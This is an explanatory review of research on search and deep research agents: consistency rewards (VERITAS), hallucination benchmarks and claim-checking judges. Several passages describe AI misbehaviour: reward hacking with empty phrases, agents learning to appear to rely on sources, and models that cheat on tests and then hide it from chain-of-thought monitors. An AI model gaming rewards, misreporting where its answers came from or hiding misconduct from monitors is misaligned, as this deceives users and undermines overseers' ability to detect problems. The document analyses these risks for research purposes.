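| DeSA | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

Search-R1's queries nearly always followed from its thoughts, but about three in ten of its thoughts did not use what the search had returned. Its score for using search results, called information-think, fell to 0.564 on HotpotQA. Accuracy did not reliably indicate consistency, since DeSA answered more questions correctly than ReSearch on both datasets but scored much lower on information-think. Zhou and colleagues write that every agent scored high on think-search, which measures whether queries follow from thoughts, but DeSA scored 0.256 on HotpotQA.

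The second row of the table shows what happened when Search-R1 was given a format reward, which rewards the model for laying out its run in the required way. Accuracy stayed about level, but the information-think score fell by almost two thirds and the think-answer score fell nearly to zero. The researchers read the traces and found that the model often went straight from the retrieved documents to another query without writing anything about what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. Its last thought before answering might say only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

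The agent that didn't write about its documents got as many answers right as the one that did, so it must have been able to take information from the documents, or from memory, without describing this in a thought. The comparison is between two separately trained models, so it doesn't prove that ordinary Search-R1 could do without its thoughts. But it does make it risky to assume that the model extracts information from a page in its visible discussion of that page.

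### How reliable the scores are

Zhou and colleagues compared alternative ways of computing two of the scores. On Natural Questions, Claude and the entailment model agreed on 94.7% of Search-R1's pairs of thought and query, so the researchers adopted the entailment model, which is cheaper. Yet they report an agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) of only 0.058. They attribute this to imbalance, because two methods that nearly always answer yes will often agree by chance. Imbalance does lower κ, but it doesn't explain a figure this low. Given how often each method answered yes, 94.7% agreement implies a κ of about 0.51. Perhaps the researchers computed the two figures on different examples.

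The choice of method made more difference to the think-answer score. Search-R1 scored 0.808 with word matching and 0.583 with the entailment model. Zhou and colleagues chose word matching because the entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the thought. But word matching fails a correct paraphrase, as the researchers acknowledge, and it passes an answer of "30" for laptops if the thought reads "the 30-day rule doesn't apply to laptops".

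For the information-think score, the researchers needed a judge fast enough to use during training. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's traces, then used 24,000 of them to train a 14-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce the labels. On the remaining 3,000, the reward model agreed with Claude 89.9% of the time (κ = 0.797). One of the paper's authors also labelled 100 examples by hand. The reward model agreed with these labels on 91 examples, compared with 87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

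It would be surprising if the imitation were better than the original, and the gap is only six examples. The judgments of one annotator who worked on the method are also weak evidence for what the labels mean. The more serious limitation is that the validation used traces from ordinary Search-R1. When the researchers applied the reward model to the version with the format reward, its labels matched Claude's on only 73.2% of the Natural Questions examples, and it scored that version 0.339, compared with Claude's 0.241. So it overrated an agent that often wrote nothing about its documents, and its accuracy dropped when another training method changed how the traces read.

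### Rewarding consistency

Zhou and colleagues then used the scores to train an agent, with a method that they call VERITAS. The agent starts from the same model as Search-R1 and learns from the same data, but its reward has additional terms:

$$R=w_{\mathrm{EM}}R_{\mathrm{EM}}+w_{\mathrm{IT}}R_{\mathrm{IT}}+w_{\mathrm{TS}}R_{\mathrm{TS}}+w_{\mathrm{TA}}R_{\mathrm{TA}}$$

R_EM is the usual reward for a correct answer. The other three terms are the information-think, think-search and think-answer scores, and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights to 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.05 for information-think and 0.02 for think-answer. They set the weight for think-search to zero because Search-R1 already did well on that measure and each extra term complicates training.

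If every score runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer with an inconsistent trace receives a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer with a perfectly consistent trace receives 0.07, so the extra terms can't raise the reward for a wrong answer above that for a correct one. They mainly separate runs with the same result. For example, if two assistants correctly answer "14 days" for a laptop, the one whose thoughts discuss the policy page receives a slightly higher reward. When the researchers raised either of the two small weights above 0.05, performance fell.

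They also delayed the extra terms. For the first pass through the training data, the agent earned only the reward for correct answers. The consistency weights then rose steadily over the next half pass and stayed at their full values. In early experiments without the delay, consistency improved but accuracy slipped, and the researchers suspected that the agent had stopped trying different ways of reasoning too soon.

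They trained one version with each consistency reward and one with both. These are the averages over seven datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | Information-think | Think-search | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.764 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS, information-think reward only | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
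| VERITAS, think-answer reward only | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Using the information-think reward alone gave the best accuracy and the best information-think score. It also raised the think-answer score as much as rewarding that score directly, so the think-answer reward seems to add little.

The information-think scores in this table come from the reward model used in training. Zhou and colleagues say they designed their evaluation to avoid this kind of circularity, and they did avoid it when comparing existing agents, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored those. But the agents trained with VERITAS had spent most of their training learning what the reward model scores highly, so their scores from it were almost certain to rise. That rise doesn't establish that an independent evaluation would show as large an improvement. The reward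 model's scores also vary for other reasons. It gave Search-R1 0.712 on Natural Questions in the earlier comparison and 0.762 in this one, a difference more than half as large as the average gain from training.

### Whether consistency made the agent more accurate

The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because they depend on reference answers. The gain is small but probably real. The version with the information-think reward beat Search-R1 on all seven datasets, averaging 0.447 against 0.431. Three more training runs from different random starting points averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The researchers didn't report repeat runs for Search-R1, so its variation is unknown. The gain over the format-reward version is about one percentage point.

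Zhou and colleagues conclude that better reasoning led to better answers. If so, accuracy should improve most where consistency does. The changes on each dataset look different:

| Dataset | Change in information-think | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +0.171 | +0.004 |
| PopQA | +0.124 | +0.013 |
| HotpotQA | +0.104 | +0.008 |
| Bamboogle | +0.093 | +0.031 |
| TriviaQA | +0.076 | +0.009 |
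| MuSiQue | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +0.005 | +0.042 |

Consistency rose most on the dataset where accuracy rose least, and it barely changed on the dataset where accuracy rose most. Seven datasets are too few to show that the two move in opposite directions, but these results don't support the idea that one caused the other. 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle account for about two thirds of the average improvement in accuracy, and Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its gain is about four more correct answers.

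The format reward also gives reason for doubt. It raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.381 to 0.413, most of the gain VERITAS achieved there, while the information-think score fell from 0.349 to 0.190. An agent could evidently improve on those questions while writing less about its documents. Perhaps almost any additional reward changes how persistently an agent searches, and this change improves accuracy.

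### Whether the early reward was hacked

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that received the information-think reward from the beginning. It had a higher average information-think score than the delayed version (0.766 versus 0.697) but lower accuracy (0.433 versus 0.447). They interpret this as reward hacking.

The reward would be easy to hack because the judge checks whether the reasoning considers the search results. An agent could satisfy it by opening every thought with "Based on the search results" and a sentence about them, then carrying on as before. This would raise its score without making its thoughts reflect the retrieved text any better. The accuracy figures can't show whether this happened, because an agent whose thoughts did become more consistent with the text could still lose some accuracy.

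The version without the delay did not lose accuracy compared with ordinary Search-R1, which scored 0.431, but it did not make the gain that the delayed version made. More than half of the accuracy gap between the two versions comes from Bamboogle, where the difference is seven questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the version without the delay was more accurate than the delayed version (0.429 against 0.423) and much more consistent (0.595 against 0.354).

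The researchers' other explanation fits their measurements better. The agent that earned the reward from the start stayed closer to the model it started from, and its outputs became more predictable, as one would expect if it had settled on a safe way of writing early in training. That could lower accuracy even if the traces contained no empty phrases. To distinguish the two explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or human readers could score both versions' traces blind. If they saw no difference, the extra 0.07 would be an artefact of the reward model. If they confirmed the difference, a developer who cares mainly about readable traces might prefer the version that Zhou and colleagues rejected.

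### Consistent text and the cause of an answer

Even a perfect judge of consistency would not show whether the written reasoning reflects how the agent reached its answer. A consistent trace for the headphones question gets the top mark on all three scores whether the agent took the "30" from the page or from memory.

Consistency training could still make the reasoning more faithful. If a thought contains the number, the number is in the model's input when it answers. An agent that reliably copies numbers from pages into thoughts may also learn to rely on those thoughts, because copying from the line above is an easy way to get the answer right. This is plausible, and Zhou and colleagues could have tested it by editing pages and thoughts, but they only compared text.

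Training could also make the written reasoning less faithful. Suppose the assistant answers from memory, and its thought reads "I know that most items have 30 days, so I'll answer 30". That thought is faithful, but it doesn't consider the retrieved page, so a judge following the VERITAS prompt should give it no credit. The thought "According to the policy page, headphones have 30 days" would get credit, even though it misreports where the answer came from. The reward encourages the model to rely on the page, as Zhou and colleagues want, but it equally encourages the model to appear to rely on it. For questions that the model can answer from memory, learning to appear to rely on the page is probably a smaller change than learning to rely on it.

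### Whether to reward reasoning text at all

This is part of a wider dispute among developers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. If a grader penalises a thought such as "I'll skip the test and report that it passed", the model can raise its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing the thought. The second outcome is worse than no penalty, because the cheating continues and a monitor can no longer detect it.

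Keeping graders away from the reasoning has proved difficult. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists several lapses at Anthropic. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of runs near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first discovery. Exposure on this scale makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence that they aren't hiding anything, although it doesn't show that they learned to do so.

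VERITAS deliberately does what OpenAI's guideline rules out, since its reward model evaluates every thought that follows a search. Zhou and colleagues have a reasonable case for this. People who use a search agent read its thoughts, and rewarding only correct answers leaves about three in ten of Search-R1's thoughts disconnected from the retrieved documents. Their agents also answer trivia questions, so they have little to conceal. And the reward encourages the agents to discuss the evidence, which is different from penalising them for admitting misbehaviour.

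Training on other rewards still changes an agent's written reasoning, even when the reasoning itself isn't graded. The agent trained with the format reward almost stopped discussing the documents in its thoughts, although the reward did not depend on what the thoughts said about them. Developers who don't grade the reasoning therefore still have to check how training has changed it.

How a developer should treat the written reasoning depends mainly on what it is for. A monitor looking for misconduct needs text that the model had no incentive to polish, even if it is untidy or incomplete. A customer who wants to know why she has 30 days needs a clear explanation that follows from the policy. A developer could serve both by leaving the model's thoughts ungraded and training it to write a separate explanation after its answer, but that explanation could be post-rationalised, just as citations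 can be.

An experiment could settle part of the disagreement for search agents. A tester could give Search-R1 and the VERITAS agents pages with edited facts, find the runs in which the agent still answers from memory, and compare how often each agent's written reasoning shows this. If the VERITAS agents answered from memory less often, and their reasoning showed it in at least as large a share of those runs, the reward would have improved the reasoning as well as its appearance. If they more often cited the page for an answer it no longer contained, OpenAI's worry would apply to search agents too.

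## How unsupported claims arise and spread in long research runs

A deep research agent plans, searches and summarises many times before it writes its report. Each summary stays in the model's input, so in later steps the model reads its own summaries as well as the sources. Some agents discard pages after summarising them to save space, and then have only the summaries.

Suppose a customer asks an agent which of twenty shops gives her the longest to return a laptop. One shop's page gives 30 days for everything except laptops, but the agent writes "30 days" in its notes. From then on it looks only for shops that allow more than 30 days. A reader who opens the cited page will catch the false claim about that shop, but can't tell from the page that the same mistake made the agent skip a shop that allows 28 days for laptops, which may have been the best offer.

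Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* by checking the recorded steps of deep research agents as well as their final reports. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 50 questions that ask for a long report and 50 that ask for a short answer. Of the short-answer questions, 25 have no answer. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and a later revision regrouped the failures into four types.

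### Four types of failure

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from the laptop search |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: fabrication | No retrieved source supports a claim | The agent reports a restocking fee that no page mentions |
| Grounding: misattribution | The cited source doesn't support the claim, though another may | It cites one shop's page for another shop's rule |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves useful evidence but neglects it | It finds a shop's laptop rule and leaves it out |
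| Intent: deviation | A planned step departs from the request | It looks up the rules for phones |
| Intent: neglect | The agent never addresses one of the user's conditions | The customer asked about opened laptops, and it ignores "opened" |
| Propagation | A later action builds on an earlier unsupported claim | It searches only for shops that allow more than 30 days |

The grounding score is the share of all claims that are fabrications or misattributions:

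$$\mathcal{H}_{G}=\frac{|C_{\mathrm{fabrication}}|+|C_{\mathrm{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\mathrm{total}}|}$$

If an agent makes 40 claims, of which 5 are fabrications and 3 are misattributions, its score is (5 + 3)/40, or 0.20.

"Fabrication" is a harsh name for some of these claims, because it includes true facts that the agent recalls from memory but that no retrieved page mentions. A claim with a post-rationalised citation is not counted as a fabrication if the cited page supports it.

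### The two-round claim check

Most of these agents are commercial products without easy access to structured logs, so Zhan and colleagues saved the web pages on which each product displays its run. Software and language models rebuilt the sequence of plans, searches and summaries, and the researchers checked the result against the original pages. A language model then split the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. It was told to leave out opinions and anything hedged with words such as "may" or "likely", so the scores cover only what the agents stated firmly.

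In the first round, software compares each claim in the report with the documents the claim cites, and each claim in the agent's notes with everything the agent retrieved. The software cuts the documents into blocks of 15 sentences and picks up to five blocks that best match the claim. If an entailment model is more than 99% confident that one of them implies the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise a larger language model decides.

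Claims that fail go to a second round. If the claim has a citation, the software looks for support in all the other retrieved documents. It labels the claim a misattribution if it finds any and a fabrication if it doesn't. An unsupported claim in the notes may be a reflection on the work so far, such as "the search has covered only large shops", so a language model checks claims from the notes against similar claims that have already passed and against the agent's actions. It labels a claim a fabrication only if nothing there justifies it. Its instructions also allow reasonable hypotheses and common knowledge, so the check is less strict for notes than for the report. Repeating a false note doesn't help it pass, however, because false notes never enter the store of claims that have passed.

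The researchers tested the first round on two public datasets of human-labelled claims. It agreed with the labels on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which draws on scientific abstracts. These datasets don't test the second round because they contain no misattributed citations or agent reflections.

For the rest of the pipeline, two people independently labelled about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of questions from 20 runs. They agreed well (κ = 0.83) and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then used these labels to correct the automatic checker over three rounds, after which it reached the "clean" level of their audit scale. The 20 runs used different questions from the benchmark, but the final grade may overstate how well the checker does on new runs if it comes from the same runs that guided the corrections.

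Even a good checker can distort low error rates. If it wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, an agent that fabricated nothing could still appear to have a fabrication rate of about 5%. The published accuracy figures don't rule this out because they don't separate wrong rejections from wrong approvals.

### Error rates in six systems

Five of the six systems are commercial, and the sixth, from Salesforce, is open source. Fabrication and misattribution rates are shares of claims, while deviation and propagation rates are shares of actions. The neglect rate is the share of the user's conditions that the agent never addressed. The noise score ranges from 0 to 1.

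| System | Fabrication | Misattribution | Noise | Deviation | Neglect | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

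Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen have nearly the same grounding score, between 0.22 and 0.23, but they make different kinds of errors. About two thirds of OpenAI's errors were fabrications, while Perplexity had more misattributions. Correcting the citation would fix a misattributed claim, because the evidence for it exists somewhere in the run. Salesforce fabricated little but misattributed more than a fifth of its claims.

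Grok's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Its web page showed only the final report and the addresses of the pages it had retrieved, so the researchers couldn't score its planning. They also had no notes to check, and they scored notes more leniently.

The same problem affects every commercial system to some degree, since the traces contain only what the provider chose to display. If a provider summarizes the model's reasoning, mistakes in the summary count against the agent. A claim also looks fabricated if the provider omits the supporting page from the list of sources.

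None of these figures estimates how often the products fail on ordinary questions. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on about 330 questions from three existing datasets and kept the 25 from each dataset with the highest average hallucination scores. They wrote the 25 questions without an answer themselves, and they call the combined set a stress test. Rates of fabrication, neglected evidence and intent errors were higher on the short-answer questions than on the reports. Misattribution was higher in the reports, which contain many more citations.

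The first version of the paper instead describes the selection as a search for questions on which a strong agent such as Gemini hallucinates. If questions were chosen partly because Gemini got them wrong, the benchmark would be somewhat unfair to Gemini. The scores hardly changed between the two versions.

### Questions with no answer

The researchers made each question unanswerable by changing one condition in a solvable question. One question asked for a song by a musician who had quoted a graduate of Columbia University, and they changed the university to the University of Idaho. They spent about 30 minutes checking each altered question. That is a short time to rule out everyone who might fit a set of obscure conditions, so a few of the 25 questions may still have answers.

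The first version reports that Gemini correctly declined none of these questions, while Salesforce declined 80%. But Salesforce answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly. The paper also gives the share of all 50 questions that each system declined, from which one can work out how many answerable ones it declined:

| System | Answerable: correct (of 25) | Answerable: declined (of 25) | Unanswerable: declined (of 25) |
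|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Salesforce declined as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so its 80% doesn't show that it recognised the unanswerable ones. Perplexity declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, and OpenAI's two counts differ by three, though the first version says these are the only systems that can tell the two kinds apart. Qwen shows the largest difference in the right direction, but with 25 questions of each kind, even that could be chance.

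Declining an answerable question isn't always a mistake, either. These puzzles are hard to solve by searching, and an agent that hasn't found sufficient context is right to say so. It is more worrying that Gemini gave wrong answers to all 25 unanswerable questions and to 15 of the answerable ones.

In the revised version, the researchers ran all 50 short-answer questions twice. The outcome changed on at most three questions for any system, so the totals are fairly stable.

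### Early evidence and repeated evidence

The noise score measures how much relevant evidence an agent neglected. Software groups retrieved passages that resemble each other into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. Each neglected cluster c receives a penalty:

$$\mathcal{P}_c=\frac{S_c\times N_{c\text{-inv}}}{R_c}$$

The penalty for neglecting a cluster is S × N / R, where S is the number of passages in the cluster, N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use, and R is the neglected cluster's rank (1 is the most relevant). If an agent neglects a second-ranked cluster of three passages but uses four lower-ranked clusters, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2, or 6. The software adds up the penalties and divides by an estimate of the worst possible total to get the score. An agent can get a low score by retrieving little, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that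 this is how Salesforce got the lowest.

A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim that passed the check, whether or not the agent relied on that passage.

With this measure, the researchers found that agents used far fewer passages from later in their runs. The noise score was highest in the last third, even though the retrieved documents had become more relevant. They call this the anchor effect and suggest that agents stop taking in new information once their context is full of early findings. Alternatively, the agents may already have most of their facts by then and be searching to confirm them, and so need fewer new passages.

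The effect was modest in Salesforce's agent, the system for which the paper gives exact figures. The agent drew 38.9% of the evidence it used from the first third of the run, compared with 33.3% for an even spread. When the researchers replaced its language model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, the share was 39.4%. They conclude that the preference for early evidence comes from how the agent is organised, not from the model. That conclusion is reasonable for this agent, though the comparison covered only 20 questions.

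Agents also seemed to prefer repeated evidence. The clusters Gemini used contained 4.0 passages on average, while those it neglected contained 2.5. Zhan and colleagues call this homogeneity bias and suggest that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance. If so, agents could easily miss a fact that appears on only one page, even when that page is a shop's official policy and the other pages are blogs copying each other.

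However, this measure is biased towards large clusters. Suppose every passage has a 20% chance of matching some claim, whatever its cluster. A cluster with one passage would then count as used 20% of the time, while a cluster of four would count as used 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), because one match is enough. The agent would therefore appear to favour repeated content even if repetition had no effect on what it used.

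The researchers checked whether large clusters were simply more relevant by comparing clusters of almost equal relevance, and every system still neglected the small ones more often. That comparison doesn't solve the counting problem. A direct test would give an agent the same fact on one page in some runs and on four pages in others, then measure how often the fact appears in the report. The revised paper has weakened a related claim, that agents neglect more evidence when they retrieve a wider variety of it. The correlation was significant in only three of the six systems.

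### How far errors spread

Propagation is below 2% in every system scored, but Zhan and colleagues use a different count when they name it as one of the main reasons that deep research agents fail.

The propagation score is the share of planned actions that build on an earlier unsupported claim. It leaves out claims that build on other claims. To analyze causes, the researchers drew a graph of the errors in each run, with links from earlier errors to later ones. Some links run from a false claim to an action that depends on it. Others join two errors when, according to an entailment model, the earlier one implies the later one.

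If an agent takes 100 actions in a run, writes one false claim, repeats it in 20 later claims and bases one search on it, the propagation score is 1/100, or 0.01, while the graph contains 21 links. A low score per action can also hide a serious problem, because one misdirected search can ruin a report. The low scores therefore don't refute the researchers' account, but the graph is weaker evidence for that account than it looks.

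A link in the graph shows only that two errors are consistent with each other, not that one caused the other. If the model incorrectly recalls "30 days" and writes it in two separate notes, the first note implies the second, and the graph shows the error spreading from one to the other. But the agent might have written the second note even if the first had been correct. The VERITAS scores have the same limitation, because consistency between texts does not establish cause.

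The timing of the errors is also inconclusive. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others fell in the first third, which the first version describes as early-stage cascading. But an error that leads to another is by definition the earlier of the two. If both fell at random points in the run, the earlier one would land in the first third with probability 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, which is barely below the reported figure. Salesforce's result is harder to explain by chance, because over 40% of its errors of this kind fell in the last third, compared with about 11% for random pairs. Its errors evidently bunch towards the end of the run. The researchers could draw these graphs for only three systems, because the others didn't display enough of their intermediate work.

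For the short-answer questions, the researchers also had a language model read each run, with the errors already marked, and identify the earliest one that caused the wrong answer. For most systems, this was usually a fabrication in the agent's notes, which suggests checking notes against their sources before the agent continues. This finding depends on the language model's ability to identify the decisive error, and it doesn't show how often a false note led to further errors before the wrong answer.

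### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested that ability directly. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right:

$$t^{*}=\min\{\,t : y(\tau)\neq y^{\mathrm{gt}}\ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)})=y^{\mathrm{gt}}\,\}$$

Here τ is the original run, y(τ) is its answer and y^gt is the right answer. τ^(t) is the run that results from correcting step t and letting the agent continue. In one example, an agent's first step matched the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions. The agent then passed those regions to a Python program and got a wrong answer.

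This definition suits questions of cause better than a link between similar sentences does. In the laptop search, a tester would correct the note to "30 days, except laptops" and rerun everything after it. If the recommendation changed to the right shop, the note caused the error. But if a run contains two independent errors that each spoil the answer, correcting either one alone may not help, and then no step meets the definition.

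People assigned the labels by reading the runs and tracing errors backwards, with suggestions from language models, so the labels are judgments about what a rerun would show. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time.

The dataset contains 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, 443 of which ended in wrong answers. Thirteen language models each read whole runs at once to find the step responsible for the wrong answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. When GPT-5 instead received the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it noticed, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

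These results make Zhan and colleagues' analysis of decisive errors less certain, because deep research runs are much longer than AgentHallu's average of 7.6 steps. However, the two tasks differ in difficulty. Zhan and colleagues gave their model a timeline with the errors already marked, while Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models fully agreed, which left the harder cases.

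The two studies agree only loosely on where errors begin. In AgentHallu, 46 of the 82 failures that began with retrieval came from summaries that misrepresented what the agent had read, which fits the finding that false notes are a common starting point. But Liu and colleagues balanced the main categories of error, so their totals don't reflect how often each occurs in normal use. Their agents also ran mostly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models.

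A third approach asks whether an agent recovers from bad information. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, planted plausible but misleading information in research tasks and scored the whole run:

$$U=\mathbb{I}(\text{answer correct})\cdot E^{\omega_E}\cdot C^{\omega_C}$$

E measures efficiency, C combines evidence grounding with recovery from the planted information, and the exponents are weights. The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like DeepHalluBench, the score penalises a correct answer with poor evidence. But it is zero for every run with a wrong answer, so it can't distinguish an agent that made one fatal mistake from one that invented everything.

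The grounding part also penalizes a few bad claims more heavily than DeepHalluBench does. An entailment model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its cited evidence, and Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of these probabilities (the Nth root of the product of all N). In the earlier example with 8 bad claims out of 40, if the bad claims each get 0.01 and the others get 1, the geometric mean is about 0.40, whereas the share of supported claims is 0.80. Agents could therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks even if both checkers agreed about every claim.

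Chen and colleagues measure recovery by counting the steps between when the agent meets the misleading information and when it next finds something useful. A step is useful if what it retrieves resembles the correct answer more closely than anything retrieved before. This measure shows that the search got back on course, but not that the agent dropped the false belief. In the laptop search, the agent could find the right shop's page two steps later, get full credit for a quick recovery, and still use "30 days" from its notes in the ranking.

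## How automated judges check claims against sources

DeepHalluBench checks each claim against the pages an agent retrieved, using an elaborate version of a common procedure. In the basic procedure, software splits an answer into single claims, finds the passages relevant to each, and uses an entailment model or a language-model judge to decide whether those passages support the claim. It then combines the verdicts into a score. Any of these steps can fail, and an answer can score well on one metric and badly on another.

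### Three scores for one answer

The supported share is the proportion of claims that at least one retrieved source supports:

$$\text{supported share}=\frac{\text{claims that at least one source supports}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Citation precision is the proportion of citations that point to a source which supports the claim:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

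Citation recall is the proportion of claims that their own citations support:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their own citations support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose a customer asks how to return a laptop and a pair of headphones. The shop's assistant retrieves the policy page and a page of common questions. Both give the two return periods, and the page of common questions adds that customers need a receipt and that refunds take five working days. The assistant's answer makes five claims:

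| Claim | Page it cites | Pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops have 14 days | Policy | Both |
| Headphones have 30 days | Policy | Both |
| The customer needs a receipt | Policy | Common questions |
| The refund takes five working days | None | Common questions |
| There is no restocking fee | Common questions | Neither |

Four of the five claims have support in at least one page, so the supported share is 0.80. Two of the four citations are right, so citation precision is 0.50. Only the first two claims cite a page that supports them, so citation recall is 0.40. If the assistant had cited the FAQ page for the claims about the receipt and the refund, precision and recall would both be 0.80, and the supported share would be the same.

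The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a tool that counts a partly supported claim as unsupported and requires names and dates to match the source exactly. On 100 synthetic answers, many of them deliberately flawed, the average share of claims it counted as supported was 0.40. An older tool, RAGAS, gave the same answers 0.52 on its faithfulness measure. The comparison didn't include human labels for the claims, so it doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

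RAGVUE can also run the same check with several judges and measure their agreement as 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If three judges score an answer 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, their agreement is 0.8. Murugaraj and colleagues point out that judges can agree and still be wrong.

### Splitting the answer

Splitting a response into separate claims works well on plain factual text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 responses from which a language model had extracted them. One claim misstated its response, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

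Rules with exceptions are harder to split. "You have 30 days to return anything except a laptop" might become "You have 30 days to return anything" and "Laptops are an exception". A judge should reject the first claim, although the original sentence was correct. Splitting can also hide a mistake. Suppose the assistant writes that customers can return headphones within 30 days even after opening them, and the policy doesn't mention opened goods. If the split drops "even after opening them", the remaining claim passes.

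According to *The Warrant Gap* (2026), earlier research found that splitting claims aggressively removes context and adds noise. One remedy is to restore the context before splitting. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model pick out the verifiable part of a sentence, add the missing context, and work out how its parts relate before dividing it. The model can also report that a sentence won't stand alone. *The Warrant Gap* instead uses the pieces of a claim to find relevant passages, but scores those passages against the full claim. In the laptop example, the judge would then see the rule and its exception together.

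Splitting a text into claims can also miss some of them, and later steps won't check the missed claims. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that an extra round of refinement reduced the number of missing facts by 37%.

Large models may not need the answer split into claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested judges on four sets of summaries with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported texts a judge accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged claims one by one, but 76.6% and 77.4% with two prompts that gave it the whole summary. The prompts also differed in wording, so splitting may not explain the gap. MiniCheck-RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller checker, improved from 62.5%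 to 68.8% when it received single claims.

### Evidence in more than one place

Some claims follow only from two documents together. If one shop allows 14 days to return a laptop and another allows 10, an agent can correctly write that the first shop gives customers four days longer, but neither shop's page supports this alone. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) checks a claim with several citations against each source separately, so this claim could fail twice even though both citations are correct and needed.

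Giving the judge both pages solves this only if it can combine them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with MiniCheck 7B, a model trained specifically to check claims. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts for a label that were right with the share of that label's claims it found. On Hover, whose claims combine several facts, MiniCheck scored 74.9, while OpenAI's o1 scored 85.3 after reading nine worked examples. On CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

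Training helps automated judges check claims that draw on several documents. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 such claims and added them to the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

Long sources cause a similar problem within a single document. *Verify with Caution* notes that some checkers accept only short inputs, so software has to cut the source into chunks. If the heading "Laptops" ends one chunk and "14 days" begins the next, neither chunk alone supports the claim about laptops. The problem is worse for research reports, because the evidence for a single claim is often spread across a whole paper.

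### What the answer leaves out

An answer can have all its claims supported by the sources because it makes very few. "The shop accepts returns" is true and supported, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know how long she has to return an item.

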